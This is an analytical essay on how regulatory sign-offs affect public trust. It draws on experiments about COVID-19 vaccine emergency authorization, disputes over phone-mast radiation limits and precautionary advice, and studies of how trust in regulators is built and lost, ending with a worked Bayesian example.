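Survey experiments found that people care which kind of clearance a vaccine has. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, ran a conjoint experiment in July 2020, before any vaccine existed. Each respondent saw five pairs of imaginary vaccines and chose one or neither from each pair. The vaccines varied at random in seven ways, including efficacy, side effects, country of origin, who recommended them, and whether the FDA had fully approved them or only authorized them for an emergency.

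A second American experiment, *Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination* (Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021), showed people seven vaccines one at a time and asked whether they would take each one or go unvaccinated.

*How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of German adults in March and April 2021, when few had been vaccinated and fears over rare side effects of AstraZeneca's vaccine were in the news. The study compared emergency authorization with "accelerated authorization", the paper's term for the European Union's conditional approval, which requires more data and a wider review. It also varied how many days the review took.

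| Experiment | Respondents | Change in procedure | Effect on stated choices | Another effect, for scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and colleagues, July 2020 | 1,971 in the US | Emergency instead of full approval | −3 points | 90% efficacy instead of 50%: +16 points |
| Kreps and colleagues, before the 2020 election | 1,096 in the US | Emergency instead of full approval | −7 points | 90% efficacy instead of 50%: +20 points |
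| Angerer and colleagues, spring 2021 | 2,030 in Germany | Accelerated instead of emergency authorization | +13 points | 20 days of emergency review instead of 5: +5 to 6 points |

The size of the effect seems to depend on how many other things people had to consider. In the first experiment, respondents compared two vaccines on seven features, and the type of clearance mattered less than efficacy or the risk of severe side effects. In the German experiment, only the procedure and its length varied. People choosing a real vaccine may be more like the first group, although in 2021 many could not choose their brand and knew little about its efficacy.

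In the German study, lengthening an accelerated review from 20 days to 150 made no significant difference to people's intentions to get vaccinated. Replacing an emergency review with a more thorough one of the same length raised the share who trusted the vaccine by 12 percentage points and the amount people would pay for it by €8 to €9. The effects were similar across political and social groups. The more thorough review also raised intentions, mostly by increasing trust in the vaccine, which is how supporters expect official approval to work.

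### Why the answers and the behaviour differed

The experiments sampled everybody, but the FDA's decision in August 2021 could influence only people who were still unvaccinated. Kreps and colleagues found that emergency authorization reduced willingness to be vaccinated by 11 points among people who believed that vaccines in general are extremely safe, a larger drop than among others. Many such people would have been vaccinated by the summer of 2021, leaving mostly people to whom the type of clearance mattered less. If so, the experimental results are compatible with the response to the FDA's decision. Full approval from the start might have persuaded more people who were cautious but well-disposed towards the vaccines, though it would also have delayed the vaccines by months.

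People's general intentions predicted fairly well whether they would get vaccinated. KFF (2021) interviewed people in January and again six months later. Of those who had planned to get vaccinated as soon as they could, 92% had done so, compared with 54% of those who had planned to wait and see, and 24% of the most reluctant. It is harder for people to predict how they will react to a particular event. They can also truthfully say that an event would make them "more likely" to get vaccinated, yet still probably not do it. Suppose that 31 of 100 unvaccinated people say approval would make them more likely to get a dose, and that it raises each one's chance of getting one in the next month from 10% to 20%. Approval would then lead to about three additional people getting vaccinated that month.

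Respondents in the experiments also read a description of the procedure, whereas most Americans did not know which clearance the real vaccines had. The real approval also gave people less new information than the experiments imply. It rested on longer follow-up of the trial's participants, but by then well over 100 million Americans had taken a COVID-19 vaccine, and hesitant people could judge by how their relatives and neighbours had fared.

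About 75% of Israelis had said they would accept a vaccine, according to Kreps and colleagues, but the first surge in vaccinations stalled at around 42%. Israel is sometimes cited as an example of people not acting on their intentions, but part of the gap arose because more than a quarter of Israelis were too young to be eligible, and uptake later rose well above 42%.

### Haste, endorsers and party

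Many Americans worried that officials would clear a vaccine too soon. In September 2020, 78% thought moving too fast was a greater risk than moving too slowly, and 77% expected approval before anyone fully understood the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, according to Pew polling cited in *COVID-19 vaccines*, a critical history of the programme. Vaccine experts had added to these doubts. Peter Hotez, a vaccine developer, publicly called emergency authorization "a substandard or lesser review". A specialist might say this to press for a better process, but the public heard it shortly before the FDA used emergency authorization for every COVID-19 vaccine.

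The presidential election increased the suspicion. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors*, a study that followed the same people over time, describes how prominent Democrats suggested that President Trump might sacrifice safety to have a vaccine by polling day. In an experiment by Bokemper and colleagues, summarised in the University of Washington's *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021), announcing approval a week before the election rather than a week after it reduced people's reported intention to get vaccinated by 14%. The effect was strongest among people with high confidence in vaccines, as was the effect of emergency authorization in the second American experiment.

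*COVID-19 Vaccination Status, Attitudes, and Values among US Adults in September 2021* reports a national survey taken after the FDA granted full approval. Among unvaccinated people who were still uncertain, 86% were concerned about how quickly the vaccines were developed and 79% were suspicious of the government. Approval could not change the speed of development, and once people believe that an authority rushed, a later and more careful verdict from it seems to reassure few of them.

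People's choice of vaccine also depends on who recommends it. In Kreps and colleagues' 2020 experiment, people were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine recommended by the CDC than one recommended by President Trump. They were not statistically significantly more likely to choose one recommended by Joe Biden, then a candidate, than one recommended by Trump.

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest evidence, from ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, an endorsement from Trump widened the gap in vaccination intentions between Democrats and Republicans. By April 2021, endorsements from Barack Obama and Joe Biden lowered those intentions among unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that Democrats still unvaccinated by then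 might have had weak ties to their party or taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. When plain information about the vaccines had any effect, it changed intentions by similar amounts in both parties.

Endorsements from experts without a party role may not divide people along party lines. In Bokemper's 2020 experiment, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised confidence among supporters of both parties. This was before Fauci became more divisive.

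These results make it a little harder to judge the effect of approval in August 2021, because many people heard about the FDA's decision from Biden. "The moment you've been waiting for is here," he told the unvaccinated that day. The experiments suggest that his appeal may have weakened the FDA's message among the people it was meant for, though nobody tested that speech. In September KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose. Gallup recorded a rise in vaccination of about six points among Republicans between August and September, their largest since April, but the Delta variant and employers' mandates could explain it as easily as approval could.

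### Did emergency authorization damage trust in later vaccines?

Wong, Alias and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating post-COVID-19 confidence in emergency use authorization vaccines*, surveyed 2,000 people in China in 2024. Around 62% said their experience with COVID-19 vaccines had increased their trust in future emergency vaccines, which are offered on less evidence than fully approved ones, and about 10% said it had reduced it. This trust was the strongest predictor of willingness to take an imaginary emergency vaccine for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, which 68% would accept. But about half feared that emergency use might undermine public trust in vaccines generally, and more than 80% had concerns about the speed of approval.

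The study offers little guidance on the United States. Its respondents came from a survey company's database and were mostly young, educated and urban. China had relied mainly on vaccines made with an older, familiar technology, and respondents there may have hesitated to criticise a state programme. They also had to recall how their own attitudes had changed, which people do poorly.

American evidence is patchier and harder to interpret. In *The CDC's management and COVID-19 vaccine recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*, some health workers who criticised the CDC remembered the emergency clearance as rushed. One complained of "small population testing", although Pfizer's main trial had enrolled about 44,000 people. Measles vaccination among American kindergartners fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. There were also school closures, missed check-ups,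 anger at mandates and false claims about vaccines in those years, so there is no good way to tell how much of the fall, if any, came from the choice of emergency clearance.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US government began to narrow both its approval of COVID-19 vaccines and its advice on vaccines in general. In May the FDA's leaders said they would want placebo-controlled trials before approving new versions for healthy people under 65. Kennedy, the health secretary, then announced that the CDC would stop recommending the vaccine for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 outside experts on the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, saying this was necessary to restore public confidence. In August the FDA ended the remaining emergency authorizations and approved that season's vaccines only for people aged 65 and over and for younger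 people at higher risk. In January 2026 the CDC reduced its list of diseases that every child should be vaccinated against to 11, down from 17. Medical groups challenged the changes in court.

The FDA was now asking for more evidence than before, and had done away with the weaker kind of clearance. As the polls in the previous section showed, trust in the agency's vaccine and health information rose among Republicans, fell further among Democrats and declined overall, although the German experiment suggested that such a change would raise trust. Respondents in the experiments judged a regulator's procedure without learning anything about its leaders. In 2025 the people in charge changed along with the procedure, and many Americans had strong views about them. The polls cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but a stricter rule was not enough to reassure people who distrusted those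 who had written it.

Some people who stopped relying on federal advice could turn to other authorities. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, which continued to recommend vaccines that the CDC had dropped for healthy children. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several northeastern states set up a similar group. The main association of health insurers said its members would continue to cover every vaccine the CDC had recommended before the committee's September 2025 votes until the end of 2026.

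None of them won over the public as a whole. In the Annenberg poll about the hepatitis B vaccine, nearly half of respondents sided with neither the pediatricians nor the CDC. Family doctors, whom most people still trusted, had to decide which vaccine schedule to follow.

Many states had written the CDC committee's recommendations into their rules on which vaccines pharmacists may give without a prescription. In 2025 several of them rewrote those rules so that pharmacists could follow recommendations from the pediatricians' society or other medical societies instead.

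## Why did official exposure limits not settle the dispute over phone masts and 5G?

People who doubt the safety of a nearby phone mast cannot refuse it, whereas those who doubted the approval of a COVID-19 vaccine could usually decline the dose. The operator picks the site, distant officials set the exposure limit, and neighbours who give up mobile phones still live beside the antennas.

### How a limit becomes a permit

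Phones and masts exchange radio waves. Unlike X-rays, radio waves have too little energy to strip electrons from atoms, but strong ones heat living tissue, much as a microwave oven heats food. Most European governments follow limits recommended by the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body. ICNIRP starts from the exposure at which heating begins to cause harm, about 4 watts absorbed per kilogram of body weight, and divides it by 50 to set a limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram for the general public. Engineers cannot measure the power that a passer-by absorbs, so ICNIRP also gives equivalent limits for the strength of the radio field outside the body. At 900 megahertz, a frequency that many masts use, the limit is about 41 volts per metre.

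A national regulator then writes the limits into its rules. In some countries, including Britain and the Netherlands, operators instead promised to respect them, according to *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018), a thesis on how people respond to health advice about wireless technology. The operator works out how strong the field will be in places people can reach. If the field is below the limit, local officials usually consider only planning questions, such as the mast's height and appearance. Where people live, the field is usually a small fraction of the limit.

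Exposure at a small fraction of the limits reassures only people who accept that heating is the danger. ICNIRP did not design its limits to prevent the subtler effects that some campaigners fear, such as damage to sperm or memory, because it does not think weak fields have been shown to cause them. In 2011 the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO) classified radio-frequency fields as possibly carcinogenic, a category it uses when the evidence is limited. A later WHO-commissioned review of 63 studies found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, according to a USA Today article filed as a public comment with the Town of Yorktown (2026) in New York State. Critics of the limits rely more on animal experiments. In May 2026 a group of them wrote to Congress citing a new paper which argued that the limits ignore cancer and reproductive harm in animals, according to the group's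 announcement in North Texas e-News (2026).

Many people also misjudge where their exposure comes from. Böhmert notes that a phone held to the head is the brain's main source of exposure, and that removing a mast can increase residents' total exposure because their phones must then send a stronger signal to reach a more distant mast. But in a small study of 20 people by Link, Eggeling and colleagues (2025), *Affective evaluation and exposure perception of everyday mobile phone usage situations*, most participants felt more exposed to masts than to mobile devices. Participants also had more negative associations with masts, but mostly for reasons other than radiation, which a certificate about radiation could not address.

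### Health and the local council in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, took its limits from American engineering and radiation-protection bodies. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress had told it to finish setting them. If a mast meets the FCC's limits, the same act bars state and local governments from refusing it because of the environmental effects of its emissions, which courts take to include health effects. Lawyers call this pre-emption, and it is also at issue in the fight over state AI laws.

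Congress wanted a national network, which companies could hardly have built if every town had set its own safety standard. But under the act, residents could tell the council at a public hearing that they feared for their children's health, and the council could not lawfully act on that fear. Many objected instead to a mast's appearance, which councils may consider, and companies sometimes sued, claiming that appearance was a pretext.

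Only the FCC could reconsider the safety question. It last updated its limits in 1996. In 2013 it asked the public whether those limits were still adequate, given the increase in wireless users and the research published since. It closed the inquiry in December 2019 without changing anything. Several campaign groups and individuals sued, including Environmental Health Trust and Children's Health Defense. Kennedy, the future health secretary, led Children's Health Defense at the time and was one of the lawyers on the brief.

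### What the court decided in 2021

In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the D.C. Circuit ruled partly against the FCC, even though it applied a lenient test. The judges accepted that courts should defer heavily to agencies on technical matters, and they asked only whether the FCC had given reasons for its decision, not whether the limits were safe.

On health effects other than cancer, two of the three judges found that it had not. The challengers had submitted studies that reported effects on reproduction, memory and movement at exposures below the limits. The FCC replied mainly by citing three statements from the FDA, which advises on radiation from electronic products. The FDA said in these statements that it had reviewed the evidence and saw no reason for concern, but it did not explain why it discounted the studies. The FCC added that no other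 health agency had asked for stricter limits. The majority answered that the agencies' silence did not show they had even looked at the evidence. It wrote that accepting such reasoning would make its review "nothing more than a rubber stamp".

The FCC tests phones against a mannequin, with a gap of up to 2.5 centimetres between the phone and the body. Critics said this understated exposure for anyone who keeps a phone in a pocket. The FCC replied that its limits had a large safety margin, but that defence works only if exposures below the limits are harmless, and the FCC had failed to explain why they would be. The court told it to give reasons for keeping the tests, and to address children, long-term exposure and the spread of wireless devices since 1996. It also faulted the FCC for ignoring a letter from the Department of the Interior about the effects of towers on migratory birds.

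The FCC won on cancer because it had given reasons in its response to two rodent studies, and the court accepted them. The dissenting judge would have upheld the whole decision. She thought the FCC was entitled to rely on the FDA, and that the studies the majority cared about were few and weak.

The majority objected that residents had to accept the FCC's verdict, which relied on a conclusion the FDA had published without explanation. The limits may well be safe, but a resident could not have learned why from the FCC's order.

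Opponents treated the ruling as a larger victory than it was. Next TV's *CHD Legal Win Emboldens Push to Halt 5G Rollout* quoted a lawyer for Children's Health Defense who hoped the FCC would now warn the public and stop deploying 5G, though the court had taken no position on the science. Because the FCC had not explained its decision, campaigners could make an accurate and damaging criticism of it.

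### What the regulators have done since

The FCC has been slow to supply the missing reasons. In April 2026, more than four and a half years after the ruling, Environmental Health Trust was still asking it to comply (Dreid, 2026, *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks*). Meanwhile the FCC has worked to speed up construction, voting on 30 September 2026 to ease environmental reviews of communications towers (Stine, 2026, *FCC Eases Environmental Policy for Communications Towers*). Law360's *FCC Eases Federal Enviro Reviews Of Broadband Projects* described the cut in reviews as substantial.

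The health department, which oversees the FDA, has moved the other way under Kennedy. In January 2026 it announced a study of phone radiation, and the FDA took down web pages that said scientists had not linked phones to health problems (Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe*). A spokesman said the pages contained "old conclusions" (KSL's *Health Department to launch study on cellphone radiation, spokesman says*). Blair Levin, a telecoms analyst, doubted that the study would lead to new wireless rules (Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026)). By late September Kennedy had opened an inquiry, which IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) doubted would add much to existing research.

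Americans who want to defer to the government on phone radiation must now choose which agency to believe. The FCC still applies its 1996 limits and is making it easier to build towers. It defended those limits by citing assurances from the FDA, which has since withdrawn some of its public statements. The withdrawal followed a change of leadership, and the FDA's parent department announced it before finishing any study of its own.

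### Extra caution in Britain and Switzerland

British and Swiss officials tried to win people over by promising more protection than the evidence required. In Britain, a government-appointed group led by the biologist Sir William Stewart reported in May 2000 that the balance of evidence did not suggest harm, but recommended a precautionary approach until scientists knew more. It advised the government to adopt ICNIRP's limits, which were stricter than the British ones. It also recommended discouraging children from making unnecessary calls and stopping operators from pointing a mast's strongest beam at a school unless the school and parents agreed.

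The government adopted the limits and sent out leaflets advising people how to reduce their exposure. It also told councils that they need not consider health further if a mast met the limits, but campaigns against masts continued. Residents of Wishaw, near Birmingham, blamed a local mast for cases of cancer there, and in 2003 someone pulled it down.

Böhmert describes 2004 interviews with the British public in which fewer than a third recognised the official precautionary advice in the leaflet. When people heard each precaution, between 40% and 50% said it made them more worried about mobile phones, and between 20% and 30% said it made them less worried. These figures are rough because they rely on people's own accounts of how their attitudes changed. In discussion groups run by some of the same researchers, the advice reassured some people who had given little thought to the risk, but it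 tended to increase the concern of those who were already worried.

Since 2000 Switzerland has applied limits about ten times lower than ICNIRP's to the field from each mast in places where people spend long periods, such as homes, schools and hospitals. Because the power of a radio wave rises with the square of the field strength, the Swiss limits allow only about a hundredth of the power. The dispute continued even so. In September 2019 thousands of people demonstrated against 5G in Bern, and several cantons delayed new antennas. The upper house of parliament had refused to relax the limits in 2016 and 2018, though operators said that they would otherwise have to build many more masts. Nobody can know how the Swiss would have reacted to ordinary limits, so this does not prove that the stricter limits failed. But if the operators were right, the stricter limits also meant more masts for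 neighbours to oppose.

### The mast fires of 2020

In the spring of 2020 a rumour spread that 5G caused COVID-19 or weakened people's resistance to it. By early May, arsonists in Britain had attacked more than 70 masts, including one that served a temporary hospital in Birmingham. Many of the masts carried no 5G equipment. People also threatened telecoms engineers at work. Arsonists burned masts in the Netherlands too.

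Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, had recently measured radio fields near 5G masts in ten cities and found that the highest reading was about 1.5% of the ICNIRP limit. This could do little to counter the rumour, because people who thought officials were hiding the cause of a pandemic had no reason to believe official measurements.

The fires are a poor guide to general opinion. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey in which 43% of participants reported high concern about electromagnetic fields. Only 13% of participants were concerned and often thought about the subject in daily life, while 30% were concerned but seldom thought about it. Campaigners probably come mainly from the smaller group, and arsonists from a tiny part of it at most.

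### Does extra caution reassure people?

In 2003 and 2004, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz tested whether extra protection would calm people, as politicians in several countries had hoped. Their study, *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), recruited 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read that there was a debate about "electrosmog", a popular name for man-made electromagnetic fields, and that ICNIRP considered current limits adequate. One group read nothing more about protection. The other groups each read about one precaution: advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible, demands by local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or the stricter Swiss limits.

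All three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened than the group that did not, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance for the advice to keep exposure low. The text people read accounted for a modest share of the variation in their answers, about 5%. Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but this made no difference. The researchers had expected it to matter, because scientific uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions.

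In a second experiment, 84 people read either the basic text or the same text plus a sentence saying that, for precautionary reasons, many local authorities wanted residents involved in choosing sites for masts. Those who read the extra sentence had less trust that public health was protected, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers typically spread). The extra sentence began with "However" and followed an assurance that the limits were adequate, so it may have sounded like evidence that local authorities disagreed with the experts. Nobody in the experiment took part in choosing a site, so we can learn little from it about what happens when officials actually consult residents.

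Later studies found weaker effects. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger experiment in nine countries, in which information about precautions raised people's sense of risk in some cases but not others. There was still no sign that this information reassured people.

Böhmert then pooled the results of the experiments that met his criteria in a meta-analysis. Precautionary advice raised the risk people saw in phones by 0.14 standard deviations and the risk they saw in masts by 0.18. An effect of 0.18 is small. A randomly chosen person who had read the advice would see more risk in masts than a randomly chosen person who had not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the advice had no effect. For questions about electromagnetic fields in general, the kind that Wiedemann and Schütz had asked, the pooled effect was similar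 but not statistically significant. Only two of the studies had measured trust in health protection, and only Wiedemann and Schütz's had found that it fell. In Böhmert's own experiments, the advice did not make people more anxious, and it did not make them report more symptoms when they wrongly believed that a Wi-Fi antenna was exposing them.

One study that Böhmert left out of the meta-analysis bears more directly on masts. Its participants found tips on reducing exposure from phones more useful and trustworthy than either a few short facts or detailed technical information. But people who read the tips were more likely to become worried about using a phone than those who read the short facts, and less willing to accept a mast near their homes.

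### Simple tips and longer explanations

The newest experiments used much larger samples from the general population. In the 2025 study, 727 Germans and 721 Greeks read basic information about 5G and health, and about half of them also read tips such as keeping calls short. In Germany, the tips raised people's rating of how dangerous phones are without precautions from 3.21 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale. The tips did not significantly change the other measures of risk in either country, and did not lower trust.

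Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, then tested whether a fuller explanation would help. They divided 2,169 Germans and Greeks into three groups. One read the basic information, one also read the tips, and one read both plus an explanation of the difference between prevention, which deals with known risks, and precaution, which deals with unproven ones. These are the average answers on scales from 1 to 7:

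| Measure | Basic text | With tips | With tips and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if one takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if one takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
| Trust in radiation protection authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

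Tips alone did not significantly raise worry, while tips and explanation together raised it by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But worry rose in small steps from one group to the next, and the difference between the group given only tips and the group given both was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the explanation itself raised worry. The group given both also had more to read, and the researchers suggest that people may take a longer warning as a sign of greater danger. Trust hardly changed. However, all the texts came from a fictional agency, and people may react differently to a real one they already distrust.

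### How far to rely on small student samples

Wiedemann and Schütz assigned people to texts at random, so their comparisons were fair, and larger samples have also shown that precautions can make people feel more threatened. The size of the effects is much less certain. The second experiment had only 84 people, about 42 for each version of the text, so the true fall in trust could plausibly have been anything from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to nearly a whole one. If the true fall were a fifth of a standard deviation, an experiment of that size would detect it only about one time in seven, and would overestimate it when it did. Most participants were also young women, and women tend to report more concern about these fields than men do.

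Wiedemann and Schütz described precautions that only governments and companies could take, such as lower limits, whereas the larger 2025 and 2026 studies offered tips that people could follow themselves. Eggeling-Böcker and her colleagues think this may explain why the newer texts caused less alarm, since readers became more confident that they could reduce their exposure. No experiment has compared the two kinds of precaution directly. If the explanation is right, the newer results are more encouraging for phones than for masts, because people can shorten their calls but cannot turn down a nearby antenna.

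Worry also depended far more on where people lived than on what they read. In the 2026 study, the text people read accounted for less than 1% of the variation in worry, and country for about 26%. Greeks averaged 4.30 for worry and Germans 2.55, and Greeks trusted the authorities less, although Greece has stricter limits than ICNIRP recommends and Germany follows ICNIRP. Stricter limits may have persuaded Greeks that there was something to fear, or worried citizens may have pushed their government into adopting them. Comparing two countries cannot show which explanation is right, and Greeks may also just choose higher numbers on questionnaires. But if the stricter limits reassured Greeks at all, they did not make them as confident as Germans.

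## When does a sign-off lead people to defer, and when does it feed opposition?

Most patients take approved drugs without checking the evidence, tens of millions of Americans turned down an authorized vaccine, and people living near phone masts campaigned against equipment that met every official limit. The three products differ in at least seven ways that might explain why people responded differently.

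| Feature | Prescription drugs | COVID-19 vaccines | Phone masts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses exposure | The patient, with a doctor | The recipient, unless an employer or the military requires it | The operator |
| Who benefits | Mostly the patient | The recipient and people nearby | Phone users in general, and the operator |
| Does the public see refusals on safety grounds? | Sometimes, as with thalidomide | Hardly ever | No |
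| Is there a trusted intermediary? | Yes, a doctor | Sometimes a doctor, often a pharmacist or a mass clinic | No |
| Is the product mandated? | Almost never | Yes, for many workers and all active-duty US troops from 2021 | In effect, since neighbours cannot opt out |
| May local people object? | They have no need to, as they can decline | They could usually decline | Yes, but American councils may not act on fears about health |
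| Does the regulator look partisan? | Fairly little until 2020 | Yes, from the 2020 election on | Little, until health officials withdrew reassurances in 2026 |

The FDA ruled on both the drugs and the vaccines, so its skill at testing cannot by itself explain why people received its verdicts so differently. The comparison shows little else, because drugs and masts differ in every row and three cases cannot show which of the seven differences matters. Siegrist concluded in *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), a review of the field, that most surveys of trust provide only limited information about cause and effect. Experiments can separate causes, but researchers have run them on only some of these features.

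### Approval as evidence about the product

People may defer to an approval because it gives them information about the product. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models this idea mathematically. The paper followed the 2008 financial crisis, when Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, wanted a safety commission to vet mortgages and credit cards. Like today's advocates of AI approval, she hoped to extend product-safety rules to a new field and make customers more confident.

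In the model, a firm has a product whose quality is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody knows it for certain, though the firm's estimate is better than the regulator's. The firm may run up to two tests. Each costs money, publicly succeeds or fails, and changes everyone's estimate. The firm then withdraws the product or submits it to the regulator, which has a higher standard than the firm and approves or rejects it.

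Suppose the firm and the regulator both put the product's quality at 0.40, as if they had seen 4 successes in 10 earlier trials, and the regulator requires 0.41. If the first test succeeds, the estimate rises to 5 in 11, or 0.45, and the regulator approves. If it fails, the estimate falls to 4 in 11, or 0.36, but a success in the second test raises it to 5 in 12, or just under 0.42, and the regulator still approves. Without a regulator, this firm would not test, because it could sell the product whatever the result. The regulator's power to refuse therefore leads the firm to produce data, even though the two disagree only slightly about how good the product must be.

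Carpenter and colleagues show that when products are approved, customers are more likely to try one and to switch to a better one, because they know more about what they are buying. This holds even if approval hardly improves the average product. The finding contradicts the usual libertarian argument that barriers to entry reduce consumption.

The proof assumes that tests are unbiased, that everyone can see the results, and that the firm cannot predict them. Much of the benefit would disappear if the firm could rehearse the tests in private or the regulator kept the results secret. The model leaves out many of the costs of regulation, and its customers understand the approval process better than the many Americans who thought the FDA approved only extremely effective drugs. Still, the model fits the weak response to the full approval of Pfizer's vaccine, which gave people little new information.

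### Approval as a warning

In experiments on electromagnetic fields, Wiedemann and Schütz tested the rival idea that people might take official precautions as a sign of danger, reasoning that officials would not act without cause. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues write that readers may notice an inconsistency when scientists know of no harm but the government explains how to reduce exposure.

The increase in perceived risk appears to be real but small. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) reported much the same small increases as Böhmert's thesis. In *Improving precautionary communication in the EMF field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft gave 1,717 Australians advice that was more consistent or that explained why the precautions worked, but this did not lower perceived risk.

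*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes an experiment in which participants tended to see more risk after reading any brochure about the fields, including brochures that covered only technical matters. Perhaps a leaflet on a subject is enough to suggest that the subject is worrying, even if it doesn't mention precautions.

None of these researchers tested an approval. Everyone in the Innsbruck experiments read an assurance about existing limits, which was close to a sign-off, and the additional alarm came from further measures. An approval might work as a warning if the requirement were new or singled out one kind of product. Few people infer from an FDA approval that a drug is unusually dangerous, because every new drug needs one. A law that required approval for only one type of software could well give that impression, though nobody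 has tested this.

An announcement can both reassure and alarm, since people learn from it that somebody checked and that there was something to check. In the British discussion groups on phone advice, it alarmed people who were already worried and reassured those who had never thought about the matter. People seem to fit official messages to what they already believe.

### Why trust falls faster than it rises

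Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues had given people 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was run and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. Some statements were favourable, such as that the plant kept good records, and others were unfavourable, such as that it kept poor ones.

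Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers. On a scale that ran to 7 in each direction, the unfavourable statements lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and the favourable ones raised it by 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust the most. A local board with the authority to close the plant raised it the most. Regular public hearings ranked well below that, and operating according to regulations ranked near the bottom, just above giving money to local charities. People may take compliance for granted. If so, a certificate of compliance does little to raise trust in a company, and a credible power to shut it down does more.

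Psychologists often explain the imbalance by a general tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Slovic added that bad events are easier to see. An accident or a lie happens at a particular time and can be blamed on someone, while another day of safe operation goes largely unnoticed.

Whether bad news affects trust more than good news depends partly on the product. Poortinga and Pidgeon found in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) that bad news had more effect than good among 396 Britons asked about genetically modified food. But when Eiser and White described the same 12 events as happening in either the nuclear or the drug industry, good news had more effect than bad on trust in the drug industry, which most participants already viewed more favorably. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues found in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) that good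 news had more effect on people who already trusted the managers of a hazard. People may therefore give more benefit of the doubt to an established agency that approves a well-liked type of product than to a new agency in charge of a feared one, which would fit the FDA's mild loss of standing over opioids.

It may also matter whether people experience a failure or only hear about it. In *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023), Chinese students played two rounds of a game for money. They could take a safe ¥10 or risk a split that would give them either ¥15 or ¥8. When students believed that a partner chose the split, their willingness to take the risk fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale after they learned of an unfair choice, but rose by only 0.40 after a fair one. When a lottery decided, the effects of good and bad results did not differ significantly. In another experiment,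 students only read descriptions, and good and bad information had similar effects.

The difference between 1.32 and 0.40 was barely significant, and the partners were imaginary. If the result holds more widely, a regulator would lose more trust over a harm that looked like a betrayal, such as one caused by a drug it had approved against its advisers' votes, than over a harm that looked like bad luck.

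### What one bad approval costs

A person with no bias towards bad news should still react more strongly to a bad approval than to a good one. Suppose that 10% of the products submitted to a regulator are unsafe. A careful regulator approves 95% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones. A lax regulator approves 95% of the safe products and 80% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, the results would be:

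| Outcome | Careful regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products approved | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe products approved | 20 | 80 |
| Products refused | 125 | 65 |
| Unsafe share of approvals | 20 of 875, or 2.3% | 80 of 935, or 8.6% |

Someone who cannot tell which regulator they face might think the two equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, they would multiply those even odds by how many times as likely the evidence is under one regulator as under the other.

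1. If an approved product turns out to be unsafe, the odds shift towards the lax regulator by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.74 to 1. The chance that the regulator is careful drops from 50% to 21%.
2. If an approved product turns out to be safe, the odds shift the other way, but only by 97.7 to 91.4, or about 1.07 to 1. The chance that the regulator is careful rises from 50% to just under 52%.
3. To cancel one bad approval, the person must multiply by 1.07 until the result reaches 3.74. That takes about 20 clean approvals.

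A body that approved five products a year would need four years to recover. The figure of 20 clean approvals also assumes that people find out about every unsafe product. If they found out about only half, recovery would take about 41 clean approvals, because a product with no known problems would be weaker evidence of safety.

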